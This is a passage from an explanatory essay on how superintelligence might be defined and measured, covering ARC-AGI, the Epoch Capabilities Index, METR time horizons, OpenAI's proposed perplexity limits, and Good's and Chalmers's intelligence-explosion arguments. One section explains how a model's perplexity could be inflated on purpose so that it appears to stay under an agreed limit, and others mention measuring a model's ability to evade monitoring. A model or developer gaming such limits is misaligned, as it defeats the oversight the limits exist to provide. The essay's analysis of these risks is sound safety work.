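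An unlucky choice of machine can also stop AIXI from trying anything new, because it predicts that doing so could lead to "hell", where its reward stays at the minimum forever. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that making the agent explore more can ease this problem. Even then, the agent's score depends on the machine used to measure it.

### Simple environments and important ones

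Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, the weights might not reflect anything people care about. A short program can specify an environment that rewards an agent for alternating between two buttons, but a realistic simulation of a hospital might need billions of bits, so its weight would be practically zero.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for the measure. The razor is advice about which explanation to believe, and it doesn't imply that success in a simple world should count for more than success in a complicated one. Someone choosing a system to run a hospital has no reason to weight success that way.

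Legg and Hutter argue that an agent with a very high score must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones, which would make it powerful and useful. This is plausible for a real learning system, since the skills it needs to find simple patterns probably help with complicated ones too, but the formula does not guarantee it. The weights add up to no more than 1, so some finite set of environments accounts for all but a thousandth of the total weight. An agent that matched AIXI in those environments and failed in all the others would score within 0.001 of AIXI's score, and the others could include every job that humans do.

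### Chollet's definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that calling a program intelligent because it gets superhuman results at many tasks confuses intelligence with what it produces. Developers can "buy" skill at any task they know about in advance, he argues, either by building in the solution or by supplying unlimited training data. OpenAI Five, for example, beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. Within days of its release to the public, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

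Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew beforehand, how much experience it needed and how far it had to generalize. The full formula covers all the different courses of training that a system might go through. Leaving that out, it comes to:

intelligence = average over tasks of (value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience))

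Value is how much the tester cares about the task, and skill is the level the system reaches. Chollet measures the other three quantities with Kolmogorov complexity, as fractions of the information in the shortest good solution to the task. Priors are the part of the solution present in the system at the start. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives in training, so repeating what it has already learned doesn't count against it. Generalization difficulty is the part of the solution that is in neither the initial system nor the simplest solution to the training examples.

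Suppose two programs learn a new card game to the same standard. For both, value and skill are 1, generalization difficulty is 0.5, and priors are 0.1. If the first needs experience of 0.4 and the second needs 0.9, the first scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 1 and the second scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5. By this measure, the first program is twice as intelligent, even though both now play equally well.

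Legg and Hutter's lookup table would fare very differently under Chollet's formula. A system that contains the solution to every task from the start has nothing left to generalize, so the numerator is zero and so is its intelligence. Yet it would outperform every human at every task and so qualify as a superintelligence on Bostrom's definition. Chollet regards a program that only stores an engineer's solution as no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof. His formula is the better guide to how a system will cope with something new, but a measure of skill is more useful for finding out what it can do today.

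*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) takes a reasonable middle position. It doubts that intelligence is only efficient learning, but accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence. Chollet doesn't claim more than this, since he describes his definition as useful for research and allows that others may be valid.

Like universal intelligence, his measure cannot be computed exactly and depends on a reference machine. The choice of machine usually matters less, because program lengths appear in fractions rather than as exponents, so a few extra bits make little difference to a solution thousands of bits long.

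The formula doesn't mention humans, but it needs a range of tasks and a value for each. Chollet says that these are subjective and that researchers should use the tasks that matter to people. He rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale and calls a human frame of reference "necessary", although he considers human intelligence a specialised ability that happens to cover an unusually broad range. For example, people find nearly the shortest route through a small set of points, but they do worse than a very simple rule when asked for the longest route. He thinks a machine could surpass human intelligence either by learning more efficiently within the human range or by covering a broader one.

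### From coloured grids to games without instructions

Chollet designed a test for this definition, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. To keep prior knowledge equal, the puzzles rely only on what psychologists believe people know almost from birth, such as that objects persist and that some things are inside others. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, uses the same format with rules that take several steps. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a paper from the organisation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, people need about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

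AI systems did poorly on both tests at first, but by July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2, as ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports. The foundation suspects that AI companies had in effect trained their models, deliberately or not, on huge numbers of similar puzzles. When its testers gave puzzles to Google's Gemini 3 as plain numbers, the model's reasoning referred to the correct colours, although they had not told it which number stood for which colour. If the foundation is right, the scores partly reflect experience that Chollet's definition is supposed to discount.

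ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player has a few keys, can sometimes click on a cell, and gets no instructions. It has to work out what the keys do and what counts as winning, then complete several increasingly difficult levels. Most of the games are private, and the designers made them different from the public ones so that practice on the public set would help less.

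The score depends on how many actions the player uses. For each level, the scorers divide the human action count by the AI's and square the result. If people need 10 actions and the AI needs 20, it gets 25 percent for the level, and if it needs 100, it gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more. The action count is a practical substitute for Chollet's "experience", since every action gives the player some information about the game. It doesn't measure what a model learned before the game started, so a company could still improve its model's score by training it on thousands of similar games.

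*ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and its test scores use human action counts as the baseline. The paper also states that humans can solve every game, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed it. Most people may still have failed some of the games. The baseline for each level is roughly the median among those who completed that level, so people who got stuck don't lower the standard.

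When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.5 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2 percent in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent, or 99.9 percent when the software around it preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize ran both tests itself, on games that are not public. With its reasoning preserved and at its maximum effort setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. Once leading models work out how a game functions, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do, although ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even when it succeeded.

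Which of Astra's scores should count depends on how much help a model is allowed. The foundation originally ruled out special software on its official leaderboard, for good reason. One such program had raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game but left it at 0 on another, which suggests that the program's designers had done much of the reasoning. But according to The Decoder, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that are available to all customers and weren't developed for the test. The 99.9 percent score seems the fairer comparison with people, since they also remember what they were thinking a move ago. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the more restrictive setup as well.

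ARC-AGI-3 is not yet solved under tight limits on computing. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) reports that a system running offline on a single graphics chip for up to nine hours scored 16.53 percent on the hidden competition games. The earlier prize-winners it lists scored about 1 percent. It also lists several systems with self-reported scores near 100 percent on the public games, but those games are easier, and the foundation does not accept scores on them as evidence of progress towards AGI.

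ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI. The games in ARC Prize's test have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the world lacks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* had raised the concern in June that this kind of test might measure aptitude at one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. Astra's result supports that concern, because Astra surpassed the human baseline without convincing the test's designers that it has general intelligence.

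### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, want to drop the word "general". The four authors, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that people seem general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the greatest chess player ever, but he and everyone else are bad at chess compared with a good chess program. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has objected that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

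They require a definition of the field's goal to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and they think existing definitions fail. They consider Chollet's inconsistent because he calls human intelligence general "in a limited sense". They consider Legg and Hutter's infeasible, partly because of the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that all methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. This criticism is mistaken. As Chollet notes, the theorem gives every problem the same weight, and Legg and Hutter's formula deliberately does not. The formula can also measure agents even if none of them does well on every problem.

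Their own proposal is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), an intelligence that can adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new tasks. The system doesn't need to have all these skills at once, and they expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, because an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry will probably be worse at each than a specialist. They reject fixed checklists of abilities because the number of possible skills is effectively unlimited, and they think human baselines can be useful early on but shouldn't set the target.

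But the definition compares the system with humans, and it doesn't specify whether the system must exceed the average person or the best one, by how much, or how long it may take to adapt. The aggregation rule is strict, because "any task" allows no exceptions. Like Good's definition, this one is impossible to satisfy literally because of games such as noughts and crosses. Elsewhere, the paper limits the requirement to "anything important", which would remove this problem, but then somebody has to decide what is important. For tasks beyond human ability, the paper requires "utility", which it leaves to others to define.

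The speed measure comes closer to avoiding a human standard. For example, a tester could record how long a system takes to learn to predict protein structures to within a certain error, without asking how well any biologist does. But the tester must still choose the target, and the choice can change which system counts as faster. If one system reaches the level of a good professional in a day and never improves, while another takes a month and then surpasses everyone, the first is faster to the professional level but never reaches the higher one. Nobody can test adaptation on every new task, so the tester must also choose a sample of tasks, which raises much the same problem as writing a checklist.

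A definition based on learning speed also has to specify how speed is measured. Goldfeder and colleagues refer to time, but a company can often shorten training by using more computers, without improving the way its system learns. Chollet measures speed by information, and ARC-AGI-3 measures it by actions. Astra learns the games in fewer actions than people do, but at a much higher cost. ARC Prize spent about $19,000 on the 99.9 percent run, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games, while it paid human participants about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 if they finished it.

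## Whether one number can measure general ability

A threshold for superintelligence needs a scale. One way to get a scale is to choose the tasks and their weights in advance, as Hendrycks and colleagues did for the AGI score. Another is to give many tests to many people or machines and check whether the scores rise and fall together. If they do, one number can summarize most of them, and nobody has to decide how much each ability should count.

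### The g factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, even subjects as different as French and music. He concluded that every test draws partly on a general factor, which he called *g*, and partly on something specific to that test. Psychologists have since found positive correlations in nearly every large set of mental tests, which is why *g* is at the top of the CHC hierarchy.

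A related summary, the first principal component, is the weighted total of the scores that preserves as much of the variation between people as possible. In the earlier example of 1,000 adults, who took two word tests and two shape tests, the component weights the four tests equally. Its share of the variation is the average of any one test's correlations with all four, including its perfect correlation with itself:

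(1 + 0.64 + 0.32 + 0.32) ÷ 4 = 57%

More than half of the rest is the difference between people's verbal and spatial scores, so two people with the same total can be good at quite different things.

Godfrey Thomson, another early psychologist, pointed out that many small, unrelated processes could produce these correlations, so they don't show that the brain contains a general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 independent processes and each test uses a random 50 of them. Any two tests will share about 25, so their scores will correlate at about 25 ÷ 50 = 0.5. With ten such tests, the first component captures about 55 percent of the variation, although no process is involved in everything. Abilities can also correlate because they help each other develop, as when reading builds vocabulary. In both cases, *g* helps predict how someone will do on the next test, but it gives no reason to think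 that improving one part of the brain would improve everything.

### A common factor in language models

In 2023, Ryan Burnell, who later led the work on Google DeepMind's ten faculties, and several colleagues compared 29 language models on 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they named reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. By contrast, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found a single component that captured 90 percent of the variation.

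Some researchers use the first principal component as a tool without deciding what it is. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested ways to predict how well models would do as agents. In one approach, they forecast a model's score on that component, then used the score to forecast the model's results on particular tasks.

The ninety percent share could come from rapid progress rather than a general factor. The share in people is usually nearer half, but models differ from one another much more than people do, because a collection of them spans several years of progress. Suppose five tests are unrelated among models of the same year, but each year's models score two standard deviations higher on all five than the previous year's, because companies use more data and computing power. Over five years, the variance between years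 is 8 and the variance within a year is 1, so any two tests correlate at 8 ÷ 9, or 0.89. The first component then captures 91 percent of the variation and reflects little more than the models' release dates.

Real benchmarks are surely more closely related than this. A fairer test would compare models of similar age and size, just as psychologists compare children only with others of the same age.

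### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark makes a poor long-term scale because models eventually get nearly everything right. Understanding AI, a newsletter, gives the example of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so even a model that always answered correctly would not score much above 93 percent.

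The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, 37 of them according to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* It uses item response theory, a method that exam designers developed to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has one capability, *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a steepness, *a*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is:

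score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

For example, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 should score 50 percent, one at 150 should score 73 percent, and one at 160 should score 88 percent. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best fit all the known scores. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that not every model has to take every benchmark. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 can share a scale without having a benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores connect the benchmarks they took.

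Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On this scale, GPT-4 scored 126 and GPT-4.1 scored 137, a clear gap between two models with similar MMLU scores. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161 in 2026, with an interval from 158 to 170. The interval extends 9 points above the score but only 3 below it, probably because few benchmarks are hard enough to show how good the best models are.

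The index is useful for tracking how fast models improve. Epoch AI found that the top score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models not trained to do this improved by only 6 points a year. But an industry-wide trend can hide differences between companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the commenter nostalgebraist broke the scores down by company and found that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025.

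Like any single number, the ECI doesn't show which abilities a model is strong or weak in. The gap between two models' scores also depends on the formula, and a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others.

Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) look like IQs, but they aren't based on human results, and it would be hard to place a person on the same scale. The formula assumes that if one benchmark is harder than another for one test-taker, it is broadly harder for all of them. This is a tolerable assumption for language models, because companies build them in similar ways, but it doesn't hold when people are included. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared, the best model scored 0.5 percent on games that ordinary people could finish, while most of those people could not have started on a FrontierMath problem. A person's ECI would have been far above or far below every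 model's, depending on which test the person took.

### Time horizons

METR, an organization that tests AI models, developed a scale based on how long tasks take people. METR timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and took the geometric mean of the successful times for each task. It then gave the same tasks to AI models and fitted a curve for each model showing how its success rate falls as the human time rises. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which its curve shows a 50 percent success rate. The scale resembles the t-AGI framework, except that METR measured the human times.

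Suppose a model succeeds at 77 percent of tasks that take people 15 minutes, 50 percent of those that take an hour and 23 percent of those that take four hours. Its time horizon at a 50 percent success rate is one hour. If the testers required 80 percent instead, the curve through these points would give a horizon of about 12 minutes. Both figures measure how long the tasks take people, and the model may take much less time.

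METR measured a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. The horizon doubled about every seven months over this period. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, reached nearly two hours. Extending the same pace from o3 to December 2026 would give about 13 hours. That is probably too low for the best models, because Epoch AI found that progress on METR's measure had been 40 percent faster since October 2024.

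Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update, that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. One difficulty is that testing whether a model has a horizon of a month requires tasks that take people longer than a month, and several skilled people willing to do each one. In METR's original study, people had at most eight hours.

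The unit makes the results easy to understand, but they again depend on the choice of reference group. If METR had timed less experienced programmers who took three times as long, every model's horizon would have tripled. Long tasks also tend to need more specialised knowledge than short ones, so a longer horizon may reflect knowledge as much as persistence.

There is no obvious time horizon at which a machine becomes superhuman. METR's scale is based on how long people take to complete tasks, but even people would have a finite horizon on it if the testers scored them as they score models. Some of METR's participants gave up, submitted wrong answers or ran out of time.

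### Perplexity

Time horizons and the ECI both depend on tests that somebody has to keep replacing. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes a scale that needs no exam questions. It measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose it gives the three tokens that actually come next probabilities of ½, ¼ and ⅛. Its log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

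(0.693 + 1.386 + 2.079) ÷ 3 = 1.386

Perplexity is e raised to that power, which here is 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0. Researchers also call log-perplexity the "loss". It is the logarithmic score that Yudkowsky and Soares describe for forecasts, with the sign reversed.

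OpenAI measures general ability on base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later stages that turn them into assistants. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. Pachocki argues that pretraining produces the intelligence and that the later techniques are mostly "harnessing" it. If he is right, a measure of prediction should track general ability better than a collection of tests for particular skills.

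The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI had tracked the number privately since at least 2019. OpenAI now measures it on text from its internal code, which it keeps out of training. The table takes the levels from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and the abilities Pachocki links to them from 杨's *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (2026). The middle column converts each level into the model's typical probability for the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

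| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Abilities that Pachocki links to the level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation, as in the first ChatGPT |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Effective reasoning in writing, which led to the reasoning models |
| Below 0.8 | At least 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to one long-standing open mathematical problem after another |
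| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | New abilities that nobody can yet specify |

From the first ChatGPT to models that solve open problems in mathematics, the typical probability assigned to the correct next token rose by only ten percentage points. Most tokens in a program are easy to predict, such as a closing bracket, so large gains on the few difficult ones barely change the average.

Some of the text is also unpredictable for any model, such as a name that a programmer chose on a whim. This sets a floor under log-perplexity, but nobody knows its value. A drop from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the remaining avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but only about a sixth if it is 0.30. 杨 reports that Pachocki acknowledges this problem and warns that small improvements near the floor might bring very large gains in ability.

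The scale also can't forecast abilities by itself. Researchers matched abilities to levels after seeing the models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's observation that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which levels. The same uncertainty applies to the next level, between 0.68 and 0.70.

Pachocki nevertheless wants AI companies to adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. A company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. He thinks that a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing some of the ideas, and that safety methods would probably not keep up.

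### The steep fall of 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. At the new rate, log-perplexity would fall from 0.76 to 0.68 in about six months.

The cause of the change is less clear. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) takes the default explanation to be that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then used two years of accumulated research and spare computing power all at once. That would produce a steep fall even if AI had not sped up the research, and the fall would slow once the backlog ran out. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's figures hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years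 apart, which fits this account.

Part of the fall might also come from how the number is measured. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can change the number even if a model predicts equally well. Suppose a model has a total loss of 22.5 on a short program. Its log-perplexity is 0.9 if the program is split into 25 tokens, but 1.125 if it is split into 20 longer ones. Mowshowitz reports concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for the change. But OpenAI made the change in 2024, so it is a poor explanation for a break in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that recent models may also look better because companies train them on more code.

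In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the perplexity of open-weight models on web text, code and miscellaneous material, correcting for differences in their tokens. The three sets of results correlated strongly, so testing on code may not distort the results much, at least for those models.

The ECI and METR's own index, MCI, don't show the same break as perplexity. On December 5, METR researchers suggested that this is because models differ in how much they gain from producing many tokens. A perplexity test scores one prediction at a time, but most benchmarks let a model reason at length before it answers, so a model can improve much more on one than on the other. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this explanation as a hypothesis that METR had reviewed less thoroughly than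 its usual reports.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But one drawback of basing a limit on loss is that each company measures it on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the curves fall but not the numbers themselves.

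Loss also doesn't reflect changes made after pretraining, especially through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) reports figures from Kaplan's reply in which Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan also gives more striking examples from OpenAI.

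| Model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

Anthropic's index is a version of the ECI that uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to the notes in *Epoch AI*, its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, but Epoch AI's public index puts the four models in the same order, so the pattern does not depend on Anthropic's private tests. GPT-4.5 is the best of the four at predicting text but the second worst on both indexes. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

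Pachocki had already conceded part of this, noting that reasoning in writing can greatly improve a model's results without lowering its perplexity. His view that later training mostly draws out abilities learned in pretraining could be consistent with Kaplan's figures. But for anyone setting a limit, it matters little whether reinforcement learning creates an ability or only makes it usable.

Ivanov estimated how fast ECI would still rise under a limit on perplexity. He fitted a formula to 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, that predicts a model's ECI from its base model's log-perplexity and its release date. At a fixed log-perplexity, ECI still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. A limit on perplexity would therefore at most halve the speed of progress, with a confidence interval for the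 remaining speed of about a third to three quarters of the current speed.

Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' closed models. If a cap stopped companies from improving pretraining, they would presumably put more money and people into everything else, and progress at a fixed perplexity could become faster than in his data.

Kaplan has the same worry, and The Rupture Brief quotes him as saying that a shift toward reinforcement learning "may be a more dangerous path". Lorica notes that a company that reached its limit could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train, then move quickly once the limit rose.

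### Raising perplexity on purpose

A limit on perplexity would give companies an unusual incentive to make their models look worse. Kaplan warns that a company can change a model's perplexity by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, so one such token in the test makes its perplexity infinite, however capable it is otherwise.

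An inspector would notice an infinite score, but a company could raise the score by a smaller amount. Suppose it alters a model that scores 0.70 so that a tenth of the probability at every step goes to gibberish. The correct token then gets nine tenths of its former probability, which adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, to the log-perplexity. The model now scores about 0.81, on the permitted side of a limit of, say, 0.76. Its developers can recover the original model by ignoring the gibberish.

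Perplexity can mislead even when nobody is cheating, because it depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more confident model gets a better perplexity only if its accuracy rises enough to justify the confidence. For example, one model that repeatedly chooses between two possible next tokens might be right 80 percent of the time but always 99 percent sure, while another is right 70 percent of the time and always 70 percent sure. The first has a perplexity of 2.53 and the second 1.84. Lower is better, so the less accurate model gets the better score. Penalizing overconfidence makes sense when judging a forecaster, but less sense when judging how much damage or good a model can do, because a user may need only the model's first choice.

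Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This would be harder to game than a single number, but companies would again have to agree on how to weight each measure.

### No human level of perplexity

In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested how well people predict the next token of ordinary web text. People did worse than even fairly small language models, none of which could have done those people's jobs. Much of what helps predict a token, such as which of two synonyms a writer tends to prefer, is of little use to a person. A good programmer would probably also do badly on OpenAI's test, because writing a program that works doesn't require guessing exactly how a colleague wrote theirs.

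If superintelligence meant greatly exceeding people at predicting the next token, it would have arrived before ChatGPT. OpenAI's leaders have called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, but perplexity only shows how much a model improves on earlier models.

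## Whether superintelligence is a threshold

No point on the perplexity scale marks where superintelligence begins, yet people talk about reaching it or crossing into it as if there were one. They may have different kinds of threshold in mind. For example, a town on a river might call the water "high" when it is above 4 metres. This is a definitional threshold, a cut-off that comes from the meaning of a word, and nothing happens to the river at that level. At 5 metres the water spills over the levee, which is a causal threshold, a level at which something in the world changes. The council has agreed to evacuate at 4.5 metres, which is a decision threshold, a level at which someone has agreed to act.

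The council chose 4.5 metres because the river can rise 10 centimetres an hour and an evacuation takes five hours. A decision threshold for AI needs a similar allowance. If a dangerous ability doubles every six months and safeguards take a year to build, a company has to start building them by the time the ability reaches a quarter of the dangerous level. The council knows how high its levee is, but people disagree about whether superintelligence has a comparable threshold and, if so, where it is.

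### A vague word with clear cases

"Greatly exceeds" and "nearly all" are vague, and an ancient puzzle seems to show that vague words are useless. If ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, then after 9,999 removals the single grain left is still a heap.

The same reasoning applies to a machine that is far better than the best expert at each of 10,000 tasks. Making it very slightly worse at one task surely can't stop it from being a superintelligence. Repeating this step enough times leads to the conclusion that a pocket calculator is a superintelligence. Starting with the calculator and improving it a little at a time seems to prove that no machine could ever be a superintelligence.

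An argument that proves both of these things contains a mistake, and the same reasoning would show that there are no heaps and that nobody is bald or middle-aged. Philosophers disagree about where the mistake is. Some think a heap begins at an exact number of grains, although nobody can find out what that number is. Others think each grain removed makes "this is a heap" slightly less true.

A third answer, supervaluationism, is the most useful here. On this view, a statement is true if it is true under every reasonable way of making its vague words precise. Ten thousand grains are a heap under every reasonable precise definition, one grain under none, and 40 grains under some. The rule that removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap is false, because every precise definition has a cutoff, though the cutoff differs between definitions.

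Every reasonable definition of "superintelligence" excludes AlphaFold and includes a machine far better than everyone at everything, so vagueness alone is no reason to give up the concept. But the range of unclear cases is much larger than it is for "heap", because heaps differ mainly in size, while an AI system can be far better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. Two people who agree on exactly how much better "greatly" means can still disagree about a system that is that much better at only some tasks.

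Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum, with Legg and Hutter's universal measure as the ideal scale. They argue that they don't need to fix the exact scores at which AGI and superintelligence begin, as long as the two are far apart. That is enough for their purpose, which is to discuss how AI might get from one to the other, but two people betting on the year superintelligence arrives would need a rule for settling the bet.

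### Good's argument, premise by premise

A vague word can still describe something that has a sharp effect. "Hot" is vague, but water boils at a definite temperature. The best-known reason to expect a sharp effect from superintelligence is I. J. Good's 1965 argument. An ultraintelligent machine would be far better than people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so it would design better machines than people can. Since people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, that machine should be able to design one better than itself, and so should its successor.

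In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) sets out the route to superintelligence in three premises. He uses "AI" for a machine at the human level, "AI+" for one above it, and "AI++" for one vastly above it.

1. The equivalence premise is that people will build AI. Blind evolution produced human intelligence, so engineers should eventually manage it too.
2. The extension premise is that AI will lead to AI+. This depends on how people build the AI. If they get to the human level by training a large model, they can try a larger one. Parents also have a reliable way of producing human-level intelligence, but they can't turn it up.
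3. The amplification premise is that AI+ will lead to AI++, because each generation will design a better one.

Chalmers qualified each premise with the condition that nothing prevents it, such as a disaster or a decision to stop. The third premise matters most for a causal threshold. It requires what he called a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the fiftieth successor is about 117 times as intelligent as the first machine. If the gains are instead 10 percent, then 5, then 2.5, halving each time, no successor will be more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the first machine. Chalmers thought the proportionality thesis was the most promising place to attack the argument. He also noted that intelligence might have an upper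 limit, or that more intelligent systems might not be better designers.

Calling a machine "10 percent more intelligent" seems to require a general quantity like *g*, which may not exist in machines. According to *The Singularity: Overview and Framework* (2012), Chalmers's reply makes it irrelevant whether it does, because the argument needs only some ability that amplifies itself and goes along with other abilities of practical importance. The second condition matters because a program that kept getting better at making itself better at chess would amplify itself but change very little else.

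AI research is the obvious candidate for such an ability, so the argument doesn't require superiority at everything. A system could surpass people at AI research years before it surpassed them at nearly everything, and the explosion, if there is one, would start at the earlier point. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, is about this earlier point and does not mention superintelligence. It warns that automating AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results.

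### Diminishing returns and the replies

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the case for an intelligence explosion rests on assumptions about growth that its defenders have not supported well enough. One of his targets is a calculation in Bostrom's 2014 book, which treats the speed of improvement as a fraction:

speed of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

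Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom suggested that the intelligence of AI systems might have been doubling every 18 months. If human effort was roughly constant over that time, recalcitrance must have halved with each doubling. If the system then took over the work of improving itself, so that effort also doubled whenever its intelligence did, the speed of improvement would grow with the square of its intelligence. Starting from a doubling time of 18 months, the formula gives infinite intelligence after about 26 months. Real intelligence would not become infinite, but growth anywhere near this fast would be an explosion.

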